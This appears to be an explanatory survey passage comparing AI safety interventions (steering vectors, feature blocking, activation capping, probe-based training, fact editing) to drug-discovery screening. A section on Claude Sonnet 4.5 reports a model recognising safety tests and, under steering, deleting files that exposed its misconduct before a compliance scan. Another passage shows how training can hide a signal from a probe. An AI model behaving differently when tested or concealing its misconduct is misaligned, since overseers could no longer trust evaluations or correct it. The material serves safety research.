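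Blocking the 20 features from the financial experiment also worked with other training data. Across six domains, it cut misalignment by an average of 93%, while incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activations had changed, worked much less well or not at all, which is good evidence that the selected features matter.

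Trying different versions of the method and reporting the best gave a larger reduction, of about 98%. This again selects a version by its behaviour, so the 93% figure is more reliable.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and performance better than inoculation prompting, two forms of steering, or a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. They didn't compare it with mixing ordinary examples into the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested five defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, and mixing in ordinary examples did best, provided that they chose the examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. The five included preventive steering, which adds an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Without a direct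 comparison, it is unclear whether BLOCK-EM is better than mixing in well-chosen examples.

### Cutting twelve connections in GPT-2

The title of *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) suggests a typical example of finding a circuit and disabling it. To make GPT-2 Small produce less toxic text, Li and colleagues described the model as a network of 158 parts with 11,611 connections, and cut 12 of those connections.

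They gave each connection a number *w* between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 the connection works normally, at *w* = 0 the receiving part gets a fixed replacement value, and in between it gets a mixture. They then trained all the *w*s, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise

loss on ordinary text − *α* × loss on toxic text + a penalty for cutting many connections

The loss is high when the model gives the text a low probability, so minimising this expression makes toxic text less probable while keeping ordinary text probable. The toxic examples were 4chan comments that a classifier had rated above 0.9 for toxicity, and the ordinary text came from web pages. At the end, the researchers rounded each *w* to 0 or 1.

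The search used two replacement values, zero and the average. Zero is simple, but some parts of the model rarely produce it, so receiving a zero may itself act as an unusual signal. The average is usually closer to providing no information. The search cut 12 connections with zeros and 84 with averages.

| Model | Toxicity of replies to toxic prompts | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
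|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned on the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic replies but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text that followed something toxic. Cutting 12 connections did almost no damage but removed only about a quarter of the toxicity. Li and colleagues suggest that cutting connections is safer partly because it gives the optimiser so few ways to change the model.

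The optimiser chose the connections by their effect on the probabilities of toxic and ordinary text, much as it would choose a steering vector, and nobody had identified a circuit beforehand. Li and colleagues say they were looking only for connections whose removal breaks the behaviour, not for a full circuit. They found the intervention phenotypically, although it acts on the model's internals.

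### The four questions applied to the four cases

| | SHIFT | Steering with persona features | BLOCK-EM | The GPT-2 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the candidates come from? | Features that affect the classifier | Features that grew in fine-tuning | Features that changed in fine-tuning | All 11,611 connections |
| What ranks them? | People's reading of each feature | Misaligned replies under steering | Misaligned replies under steering, then the penalty on the chosen features | Loss on toxic and ordinary text |
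| Did anyone name an internal cause first? | Yes | No | Yes, before the blocked training | No |
| Would the team have dropped the work if the cause had proved false? | Probably | Probably not | Probably | There was no named cause |
| Class | Target-based | Mechanism-informed | Target-based | Phenotypic |

The persona features are the most debatable entry. Wang and colleagues expected changes in the activations to explain the misalignment, but they had no particular feature in mind and ranked the candidates by behaviour. Steering with the strongest feature would have worked just as well if "toxic persona" had turned out to be the wrong name for it.

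Subtracting a feature from a model's activations is both a test of the feature and a possible treatment. When Wang and colleagues screened 1,000 features for causes, they were also screening 1,000 interventions, so measuring behaviour did more than validate a target. The experiments that gave mice the leukaemia gene also measured an effect on the whole animal, but this doesn't make imatinib a phenotypic drug, because the experiments didn't provide a treatment and researchers still had to find one.

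BLOCK-EM separates locating the mechanism from acting on it. It uses steering to choose the features, then keeps that set fixed while training the model to hold their activations down. The choice of *λ* still depends partly on behaviour, so the method doesn't fit the target-based category perfectly.

SHIFT is the clearest target-based case. People chose which features to remove based on what they thought the features represented, without seeing the classifier's results on the balanced test.

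### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one layer's attention components in a language model, a later layer often did more of the same work.

The model had 7 billion weights and 32 layers. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, from which the model calculates its final scores for possible next words. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each layer contributes directly to the chosen word's score, and how the other layers' contributions change after an ablation.

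When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer normally adds 2 points to the score for "baseball", ablating it lowers the final score by only 0.6 because later layers make up the other 1.4. Someone who measured only the final score would greatly underestimate the layer's normal contribution.

Part of the recovery comes from later attention layers, which contribute more. The rest comes from components near the end of the model that normally reduce the leading word's score, and reduce it less when it is already lower. Some researchers had attributed this kind of backup to dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

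McGrath and colleagues found that later components usually compensated only partly for an ablation, so removing an important component still lowered the final score somewhat. They recommend measuring how the later components respond as well as how far the final score falls. A small improvement after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that a safety team chose the wrong target.

Compensation can also develop over time if training continues. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model for longer, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty on the 20 features. This differs from the hydra effect, which appears immediately and requires no change to the weights. They considered three explanations:

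- *The features had changed meaning.* This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations accurately.
- *Layers after the blocked one had learned to bypass it.* This wasn't necessary, since misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers.
- *Earlier layers had found other directions at the blocked layer that did the same job.* Patching supported this explanation. When the researchers replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model as it wrote each word, the misalignment disappeared.

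A new search at layer 20 found more features that could control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. A team that uses BLOCK-EM therefore has to keep checking for more such features.

### When a patch opens a path the model doesn't use

Patching can fail in the opposite way, by making an unimportant direction look important. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network so small that anyone can check the arithmetic. It takes in a number *x*, computes three activations and produces an output:

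*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*

The first activation varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the number from input to output.

Suppose researchers run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in activations from a run on *x* = 5. The last row of the table uses the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first and second activations.

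| What the researchers patch | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third activation | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction *v* | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along *v* has a normalised effect of 1, the same as patching the third activation, although the network doesn't use *v* to carry the number. The two inputs differ along *v* only because of the first activation, but transferring that difference along *v* also moves the second activation away from zero, which changes the output.

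Ablating *v* doesn't expose the mistake. When *x* = 1, ablation leaves hidden activations of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, so the output appears to depend on *v*. This happens because directional ablation here gives the same result as patching from a run on *x* = 0.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that introduce Mary and John and then describe John giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention components pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later components use this position to copy the other name. Patching in the position signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should therefore make the model favour "John".

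They trained a direction in one of the model's MLPs to have this effect. MLPs are components that process each position in the text separately. This one lay between the two groups of attention components, but the earlier research had found that it contributed little to the task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

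| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output, like the first activation in the small network. This MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space can't affect anything later. Patching the disconnected part alone did nothing, yet removing it from the trained direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. If the model used the direction, removing the disconnected part should make little difference.

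Researchers can therefore check a direction by splitting it into the part that later components receive and the part that they ignore, then repeating the patch with only the first part. In a comparable check, the effect of patching the residual stream direction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching can locate a real mechanism, and that directions in the residual stream are less likely to be misleading than those inside an MLP. They also use the illusion to explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that doesn't store it.

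They concede that calling *v* an illusion in the small network depends partly on how its three activations are described, because in rotated coordinates *v* can take the role of the direction that carries the number. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, which makes the objection less convincing.

An optimiser found the trained direction in the MLP using only the model's predictions, so the direction had the same weakness as a steering vector found by optimisation. The persona features have some protection against this problem. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't reward features for changing the model's replies, and the features in BLOCK-EM come from the output of a whole layer, which is part of the residual stream. But researchers then selected from those features by their effect on behaviour, so random controls like those in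 *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* are still needed.

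## Techniques that combine behavioural selection with knowledge of internals

Wang and colleagues used a model's internals to choose which persona features to test, then ranked the features by how often each one produced misaligned replies to decide which to keep. Many safety techniques combine internals and behaviour in this way. Drug researchers call a similar compromise mechanism-informed phenotypic screening.

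### A drug screen built around one known pathway

Drug Target Review's *Phenotypic and target-based screening* credits the term "mechanism-informed" to Moffat, Rudolph and Bailey, who used it in a 2014 review of cancer drugs. Screens for compounds that simply kill cancer cells had produced much of standard chemotherapy, but they seemed unlikely to produce drugs that work in new ways. A mechanism-informed screen also tests compounds on living cells, but it measures something researchers already have reason to connect with the disease, such as the activity of one pathway.

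Zaini, Müller and colleagues (2017) describe a drug screen that combines behavioural selection with knowledge of internals in *A screening strategy for the discovery of drugs that reduce C/EBPβ-LIP translation*. They wanted a drug that imitates calorie restriction, which lengthens life in nearly every species studied. Cells make a protein called LIP that seems to work against the benefits of calorie restriction. Mice with a genetic change that keeps LIP low burn more fat and respond better to insulin without eating less.

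The researchers engineered human cells to make two light-producing enzymes. The output of one tracks production of LIP, and the output of the other tracks production of a related protein from the same gene. A fall in the ratio of the first to the second suggests that a drug lowers LIP in particular. Of 780 approved drugs, 45 lowered the ratio by more than three standard deviations. The researchers followed up the four strongest, and only the antiviral adefovir dipivoxil also worked in two other cell lines. It made mouse liver-cancer cells burn more fat, and the effect went away when the researchers had the cells make extra LIP.

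That last experiment is evidence that the drug works through LIP. But nobody had to decide beforehand which molecule the drug should bind to, and the drug could act on any step that leads to LIP.

The screen is close to target-based work, because LIP was a named cause and the first ranking measured the effect on it. Zaini and colleagues used their knowledge of internals in a specialised assay, which they ran on a general library, whereas AI researchers tend to use such knowledge to build a specialised library, which they test with an ordinary evaluation.

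### Vectors made from contrasting examples

Developers make a contrastive steering vector by averaging a model's activations on examples with a trait and subtracting the average on examples without it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computes the vector from hundreds of pairs of examples, whereas an earlier method used one pair, and adds it at every position after the prompt. The two examples in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the trait and one for its opposite. The subtraction cancels whatever the two examples share, such as the topic. It cancels the effect of the letters only if the trait is the answer "A" about as often as "B".

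With *N* pairs, the vector is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*₊ᵢ − *h*₋ᵢ)

where *h*₊ᵢ and *h*₋ᵢ are the activations for the two members of pair *i*. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this choice minimises the average of ‖*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*‖², the squared error left after adding *v* to the example without the trait. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 0) and (4, 2). The mean, (3, 1), leaves a total squared error of 2 + 2 = 4, while (2, 0) fits the first pair perfectly but leaves an error of 8 on the second.

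The theorem is about distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee the largest change in behaviour. But in tests on a Llama chat model, the mean difference scored higher on all seven behaviours than vectors that Im and Li made in three other ways.

They also used behaviour to set up the comparison. They chose layer 13 because steering worked best there, and they tried six strengths for each vector on a validation set before reporting results on separate questions. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) likewise tests a vector at every layer of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A team that tried six strengths at each of 32 layers would be choosing among 192 candidates, so it would need to test the best one on fresh prompts, just as it would if it were choosing among 192 fine-tuned models.

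The persona vector method, introduced in 2025, automates the writing of examples. Developers provide a trait's name and a short description, and a language model writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to show its opposite, and questions to go with both. The developers average the activations over each set of replies and take the difference between the two averages to get the vector. They compare layers by how strongly each layer's vector brings out the trait. Kaczér and colleagues used a persona vector for "evil" when they tested preventive steering.

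A third way to make the vector is to train a predictor. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, label prompts by whether they contain a concept, sometimes using as few as 64, and train a predictor *f* at each layer to guess the label from the activations. They then look for the direction in which small changes to the activations alter the prediction most. To find it, they compute the matrix

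*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*h*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*h*ᵢ)ᵀ

and take its top eigenvector, the direction along which the squared slope of *f* is largest on average. If *f* depended only on 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, every gradient would point along (2, 1), and so would the vector. A curved *f* has gradients that point in different directions, and the eigenvector summarises them. Beaglehole and colleagues add one such vector at every layer and set the strength separately for each concept and model.

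All three methods are mechanism-informed. Researchers assume that a trait has a direction in the model's activations, use that assumption to generate candidate vectors, and then choose the layer and strength by testing the model's behaviour. They would probably keep using a vector that reduced flattery even if someone showed that it represents something other than flattery.

### Whether a direction that separates examples is a cause

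Suppose a toy model has two activations, the first for praise and the second for reply length. Flattering replies average (4, 6) and candid ones average (1, 2), with the difference in the second activation arising because the flattering replies in this sample are longer. The contrastive vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). It separates the two groups, but its length component is larger than its praise component. Subtracting it will make the model less flattering and also make its replies much shorter. A team that measures only flattery will miss the second effect and conclude that the vector represents flattery alone.

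Beaglehole and colleagues found what looks like this problem in a real model. They trained predictors on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect invented facts in question answering. A logistic predictor at the best single layer was right 92.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 71.0% when they used the directions learned from question answering to detect invented facts in replies to general queries. Their own kind of predictor fell only from 91.6% to 82.0%, so although the general test may be harder, the logistic direction had probably picked up something specific to question answering.

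A direction that separates examples well on new data may still have little influence on the model's replies. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) treat this influence as a separate question in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They took hospital discharge notes that medical coders had already labelled by diagnosis, grouped the diagnoses into 17 categories, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that track each category. In five Qwen-family models, the best single feature at the best layer reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 on notes not used to choose it. The AUC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random note from the category than on one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

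To test for causal influence, Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a direction for each category and added it while the model chose a diagnosis. They tried every layer and ten strengths on half the notes, then reported the effect of the best setting on the other half. Four controls each changed one element of the experiment, and any effect that a control reproduced could not count as evidence of the concept's influence. They conclude that the directions causally influence the models' answers. But in a simulation of clinical use, steering with these directions added only 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases on the Qwen models. The models may already have been using most of the information, in which case stronger steering would add little.

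Naming a contrastive vector after the behaviour used to build it also explains very little. For example, a team might subtract candid replies from flattering ones, call the result the flattery direction, and conclude that the flattery direction causes flattery. A more informative hypothesis names something other than the behaviour, such as a signal that the user wrote the plan. The team can then build the vector from examples that differ in authorship but contain no flattery, and test whether it changes flattery. If it does, the effect can't be explained by how the examples were chosen.

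### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing misalignment

Anthropic ran an experiment of this more informative kind before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model often wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, and did so more often as training went on. After writing this, models rarely do anything harmful. The good test results might therefore depend partly on the model recognizing the tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and the model might behave worse in real use.

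The clearest case was a set of 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model could act badly for its own benefit. In one, it could delete files that revealed its own misconduct before a compliance scan took place. The model took no misaligned action in any of the 100, but in over 80% it wrote that it might be in a test. The honeypots also resembled scenarios from its training, which is another reason to be cautious about the score.

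The model might recognise a test without writing that down, so counting only the replies that don't mention a test might not fix the problem. Anthropic therefore looked inside the model. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared the finished model with an early version from the later stages of training. Several of the features whose activation on the misalignment tests had grown most responded to fake or fictional content. One feature promoted words such as "fake" and "suspicious", and another responded to discussions of AI safety.

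The researchers then assembled 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Four were features that had grown, and six were other features they had found less systematically. The remaining four were contrastive, each made from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". None of these prompts mentioned good or bad conduct. The researchers subtracted each vector in turn from the activations at every position and ran the tests again.

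| Test | Replies that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, vectors subtracted | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

People often summarise the honeypot result as a rise from 0% to about 8%, but the second figure comes from the most effective of 14 steering vectors. That vector gave a rate of 8 to 9%, while most gave 1 to 5% or none at all. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text. The 8% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave outside a test, though a bad case is still worth knowing about in a safety audit.

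Steering could also have raised the rate of misaligned actions by damaging the model. To check, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones. These produced no misaligned actions and reduced the model's remarks about tests by less. General damage is therefore less likely, but some doubt remains because in one transcript, with a vector subtracted, the model deleted the incriminating files without any of the written reasoning that usually comes before such an action. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model prone to taking whatever actions are available, or may have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

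In the same transcript, the model without steering refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test, but subtracting a vector for testing changed its decision. If the vector does represent testing, the model may have detected the test and acted accordingly without saying so.

The researchers also tested whether the features matter without steering. They used 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often to leave enough other replies to study. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the activations of four features predicted which were misaligned, weakly but better than chance. The features therefore explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. Recognising a test may merely make the model's ethical principles more prominent in its computation,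 with no intent to deceive.

By the four questions, this is mechanism-informed work with an unusually clear hypothesis. The researchers first named a suspected internal cause distinct from the behaviour they measured. But they tuned the steering by its effect on behaviour and didn't measure how completely each vector removed the signal before looking at the results. The evidence most resembles target validation, because it shows that changing the suspected cause can change the behaviour.

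This steering was an unusual intervention, however, because it made the model behave worse. The researchers used it to correct a measurement. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0%, and steering gave them some idea of how much that score depended on the model recognising the test. They concluded that recognition explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models, since even the most effective vector left Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate below Claude Sonnet 4's.

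The problem has continued in later models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internals appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Anthropic picked some of its features by looking at the texts that activate them, which is how researchers usually name features. These texts show what a feature detects, but a feature that detects praise in a user's message may not make the model any more likely to write praise.

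*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures features' input and output roles separately in the Gemma 2 family of models. Both scores use the logit lens, a shortcut that skips the remaining layers and reads the words a feature would make most probable directly from its direction. For a praise feature, these might be "excellent" and "brilliant". The input score is high if the feature is active on text that contains those words. The output score is high if adding the feature to the activations and running the model normally makes those words more probable. Features with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

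In a hypothetical case, a team finds two features labelled "praise". One responds to every compliment in a thousand texts, but adding it doesn't change the model's replies. The other responds to only some of the compliments, but adding it doubles the frequency of "excellent" in the replies. A team that chose features by reading the texts that activate them would pick the first, and might then wrongly conclude that features are useless for steering.

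This result is consistent with the success of SHIFT, where people inspected features and removed those related to gender. SHIFT corrected a classifier that takes the language model's activations as input. What a feature detects matters a great deal there, because the classifier can use the feature whether or not it affects the words the model would write.

Statistical selection has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines the common practice of ranking features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour and keeping the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, the top-ranked features weren't the best set for steering. One reason seems to be that sparse autoencoders sometimes split one concept into several features. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a vector trained to detect the behaviour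 tended to steer about equally well, including some that correlation ranking would leave out.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, combine both kinds of information at the level of individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in the outputs of attention components. They first calculate how much each neuron's average activation differs between prompts where the model does a task and prompts where it doesn't. They then multiply this difference by the gradient to estimate its effect on the right answer, much as Marks and colleagues did for features. A neuron with an activation difference of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 gets an estimate of 0.04, so it ranks below a neuron with a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.6, which gets 0.3. They use these estimates to choose which neurons to change, and the activation differences to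 set the change to each one.

When Ernst and colleagues tested some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for English-to-French translation, a few made the right answer less likely, and the best strength for one neuron depended on what they did to another. They therefore use the estimates only as a starting point and refine the set in up to 50 further steps, measuring the error again at each step with the current changes in place. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, was usually enough to make the model do the task. The tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital, so it is not yet known whether a behaviour as varied as flattery depends on so few neurons.

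Selecting features or neurons by their effect on the model's output makes a technique more phenotypic. Knowledge of internals supplies the candidates, but the output score is a small behavioural test that each one has to pass. A feature's label then matters mainly for deciding which candidates to test first.

### Training losses that act on activations

Steering must be applied whenever the model runs. Some developers instead train the weights to change the activations permanently, using a loss based on activations, either alone or together with text. BLOCK-EM does this for particular features, while two well-known methods from 2024 do it without identifying specific features.

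The first, representation misdirection for unlearning, aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Developers choose a layer and a random direction *u*, scaled to length one. Let *h* be the activations of the model in training at that layer, and *h*₀ those of a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises

‖*h* − *cu*‖² on dangerous text + *α*‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on ordinary text

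The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations on other text where they were. Suppose *c* = 10 and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), so the point is (6, 8). Two dangerous questions might start with activations of (1, 2) and (3, 0), which give losses of 61 and 73. If training succeeded completely, both would end at (6, 8). The later layers would then receive the same numbers for either question, so the model couldn't answer them differently.

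The second method goes by the name "circuit breakers". On harmful text, its loss is

max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀))

which is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the original ones or point away from them. If *h*₀ = (3, 4), training could move *h* to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. A second term again holds the activations on ordinary text in place. The hope is that the model can't continue a harmful reply from activations so unlike the ones that used to produce it.

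Circuit breakers are named after the electrical device that cuts the power when something goes wrong, and the method does not involve locating a circuit in the model. It differs from the method in *Circuit Breaking*, which cut connections in GPT-2, but neither starts from an identified mechanism.

These methods use only very general knowledge of internals. Their developers assume that activations at the chosen layer carry the meaning of the text, and that later layers depend on those activations. They don't claim to know which component stores the knowledge or produces the harm, and they could apply the same loss to an unrelated topic, such as cooking recipes, by changing the example texts. They choose the layer and the constants by testing what the trained model can still do. Both methods are therefore phenotypic with an internal training signal, like Mack and Turner's search for vectors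 that change later activations.

BLOCK-EM's loss has much the same formula, since it also penalises departures from a frozen copy. It belongs in a different class because Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their 20 features for a causal effect before training against them.

### Internal probes as a training signal

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether something, such as an invented fact, is present. The predictors that Beaglehole and colleagues trained are probes. Developers can use a probe's output as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, or add it to the loss, so that training discourages whatever the probe detects.

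A probe can pick up information that a reader of the text would miss. On one test of invented facts, Beaglehole and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy by combining probes from all the layers of the Llama model, while GPT-4o, judging only the text, reached 65.2%. On another test, their best probe reached 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%. A reward based on this second probe would be wrong nearly a third of the time, and training would tend to steer the model towards replies that the probe wrongly scores as good.

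A more accurate probe is still vulnerable, because training can change the activations it reads. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, and that both are 1 when the model invents a fact:

| | Activations on an invented fact | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | 1 |
| The model stops inventing facts | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The model invents facts but stores the signal differently | (0, 1) | 0 |

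The outcomes in the last two rows get the same reward. Which one training reaches depends on which change is easier to make, and developers can't tell from the probe which one it reached. A loss that passes gradients through the probe is probably riskier than a reward, because the optimiser then computes exactly which changes to the activations will lower the probe's reading, whereas a reward only indicates which replies scored well.

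Something similar happened in BLOCK-EM's long training runs, where misalignment returned through other directions at the same layer. A partial safeguard is to keep a second probe out of training, or to train a new one afterwards. In the last row of the table, a new probe would find the signal in the second activation. Developers also need an ordinary evaluation of how many facts the model invents, since a probe that finds nothing may be a poor probe.

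How the approach is classified depends on how the developers use the probe's reading. If they have shown that the direction causes the behaviour, and they select the model that most reduces activation along that direction, the approach is target-based. If the probe only shapes the training and an evaluation picks the final model, the approach is mechanism-informed. A third option, tempting because it takes less work, is to select by the probe without testing whether its direction causes the behaviour, much like a target-based drug programme that skipped target validation.

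### Limiting activations along an assistant axis

Steering adds the same vector to every reply, including replies that need no correction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the method doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. A vector that is right for a very flattering reply may be far too strong for a mildly flattering one.

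Activation capping acts only when the activations pass a limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to persona drift, in which a chat model gradually moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. The axis is a direction in the activations, and a lower value along it means that the model is further from that character. Let *u* be the axis scaled to length one and *τ* the lowest permitted value. If *h*·*u* is below *τ*, capping replaces *h* with

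*h* + (*τ* − *h*·*u*)*u*

and otherwise it leaves *h* alone. With *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 3, the activations (3, 4) have a value of 5 and stay as they are. The activations (2, 1) have a value of 2, so capping moves them to (2.6, 1.8), which has a value of exactly 3. "Capping" is a slightly confusing name for this, because the limit is a floor.

In the method's case studies, drift had three sources: a single jailbreak prompt, a user who escalated slowly over a long conversation, and the subject of the conversation itself. In conversations of the third kind, models reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts although the user had not been looking for unsafe behaviour. To test capping, the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages and applied the floor at every position. Harmful behaviour decreased, and the assistant character stayed more stable.

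A replay is a somewhat artificial test, because the user's later messages respond to what the uncapped model said, and a person who received a more sensible reply might have written something different. The users in these studies were also people or AI models playing users who might lead a model astray.

Capping is mechanism-informed because its axis comes from studying how activations differ between characters, but its limits are chosen from measured results. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the floor is the 25th percentile of the values in a calibration set, which gave the best balance between safety and capability. The best layers for Qwen3-32B were 46 to 53. A floor at the 25th percentile would change about a quarter of the calibration activations.

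The same paper finds that limits calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. It measures where the model's default state in each language lies along the English axis, subtracts the English floor and averages the difference over the eight layers. A negative result means capping would alter the model's ordinary replies in that language. Suppose the floor is 10 and the default state is 14 in English, 8 in a second language and 25 in a third. Capping would interfere with normal conversation in the second language. In the third, the model could drift by 15 before the floor took effect, compared with 4 in English. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the floor for each language and check that the English axis still represents the assistant character in that language.

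## Does knowing the mechanism lead to better interventions?

Developers who limit activations along the assistant axis have to recalibrate the limit for each language. A team that acts on the true cause of a behaviour might hope to avoid this. If one circuit produces a model's flattery in every language and does nothing else, silencing it should stop the flattery in all of them without changing the model's other behaviour.

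By this argument, target-based interventions should work better than phenotypic ones on untested inputs and have fewer side effects. This assumes that researchers can find the cause, that intervening where they find it works well, and that the cause affects little else. Research on editing facts in models gives the most direct evidence about where to intervene.

### Editing a fact where the model seems to store it

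*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where a model stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", but the corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The researchers then restore the clean activations at one layer and position at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

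Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last fragment of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention components. They therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

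To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats one weight matrix in an MLP, *W*, as a memory. The key *k* is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and *Wk* is the value that the memory returns. To make the key return a new value *v*, ROME replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + *v* − *Wk* = *v*, as intended. The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

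Suppose *C* and *W* are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *k* = (1, 0) and *v* = (3, 2). After the edit, the key (1, 0) returns (3, 2), while the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). The key (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes from (1, 1) to (3, 3). Side effects therefore depend on how much the keys of other facts overlap with the edited key.

ROME finds *v* by optimising for the value that makes the model give the new answer. It therefore uses a claim about the mechanism to choose where to edit, and the model's output to choose what to write there. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. On a harder set of false statements, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings without affecting other subjects, while each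 rival method achieved only one of these.

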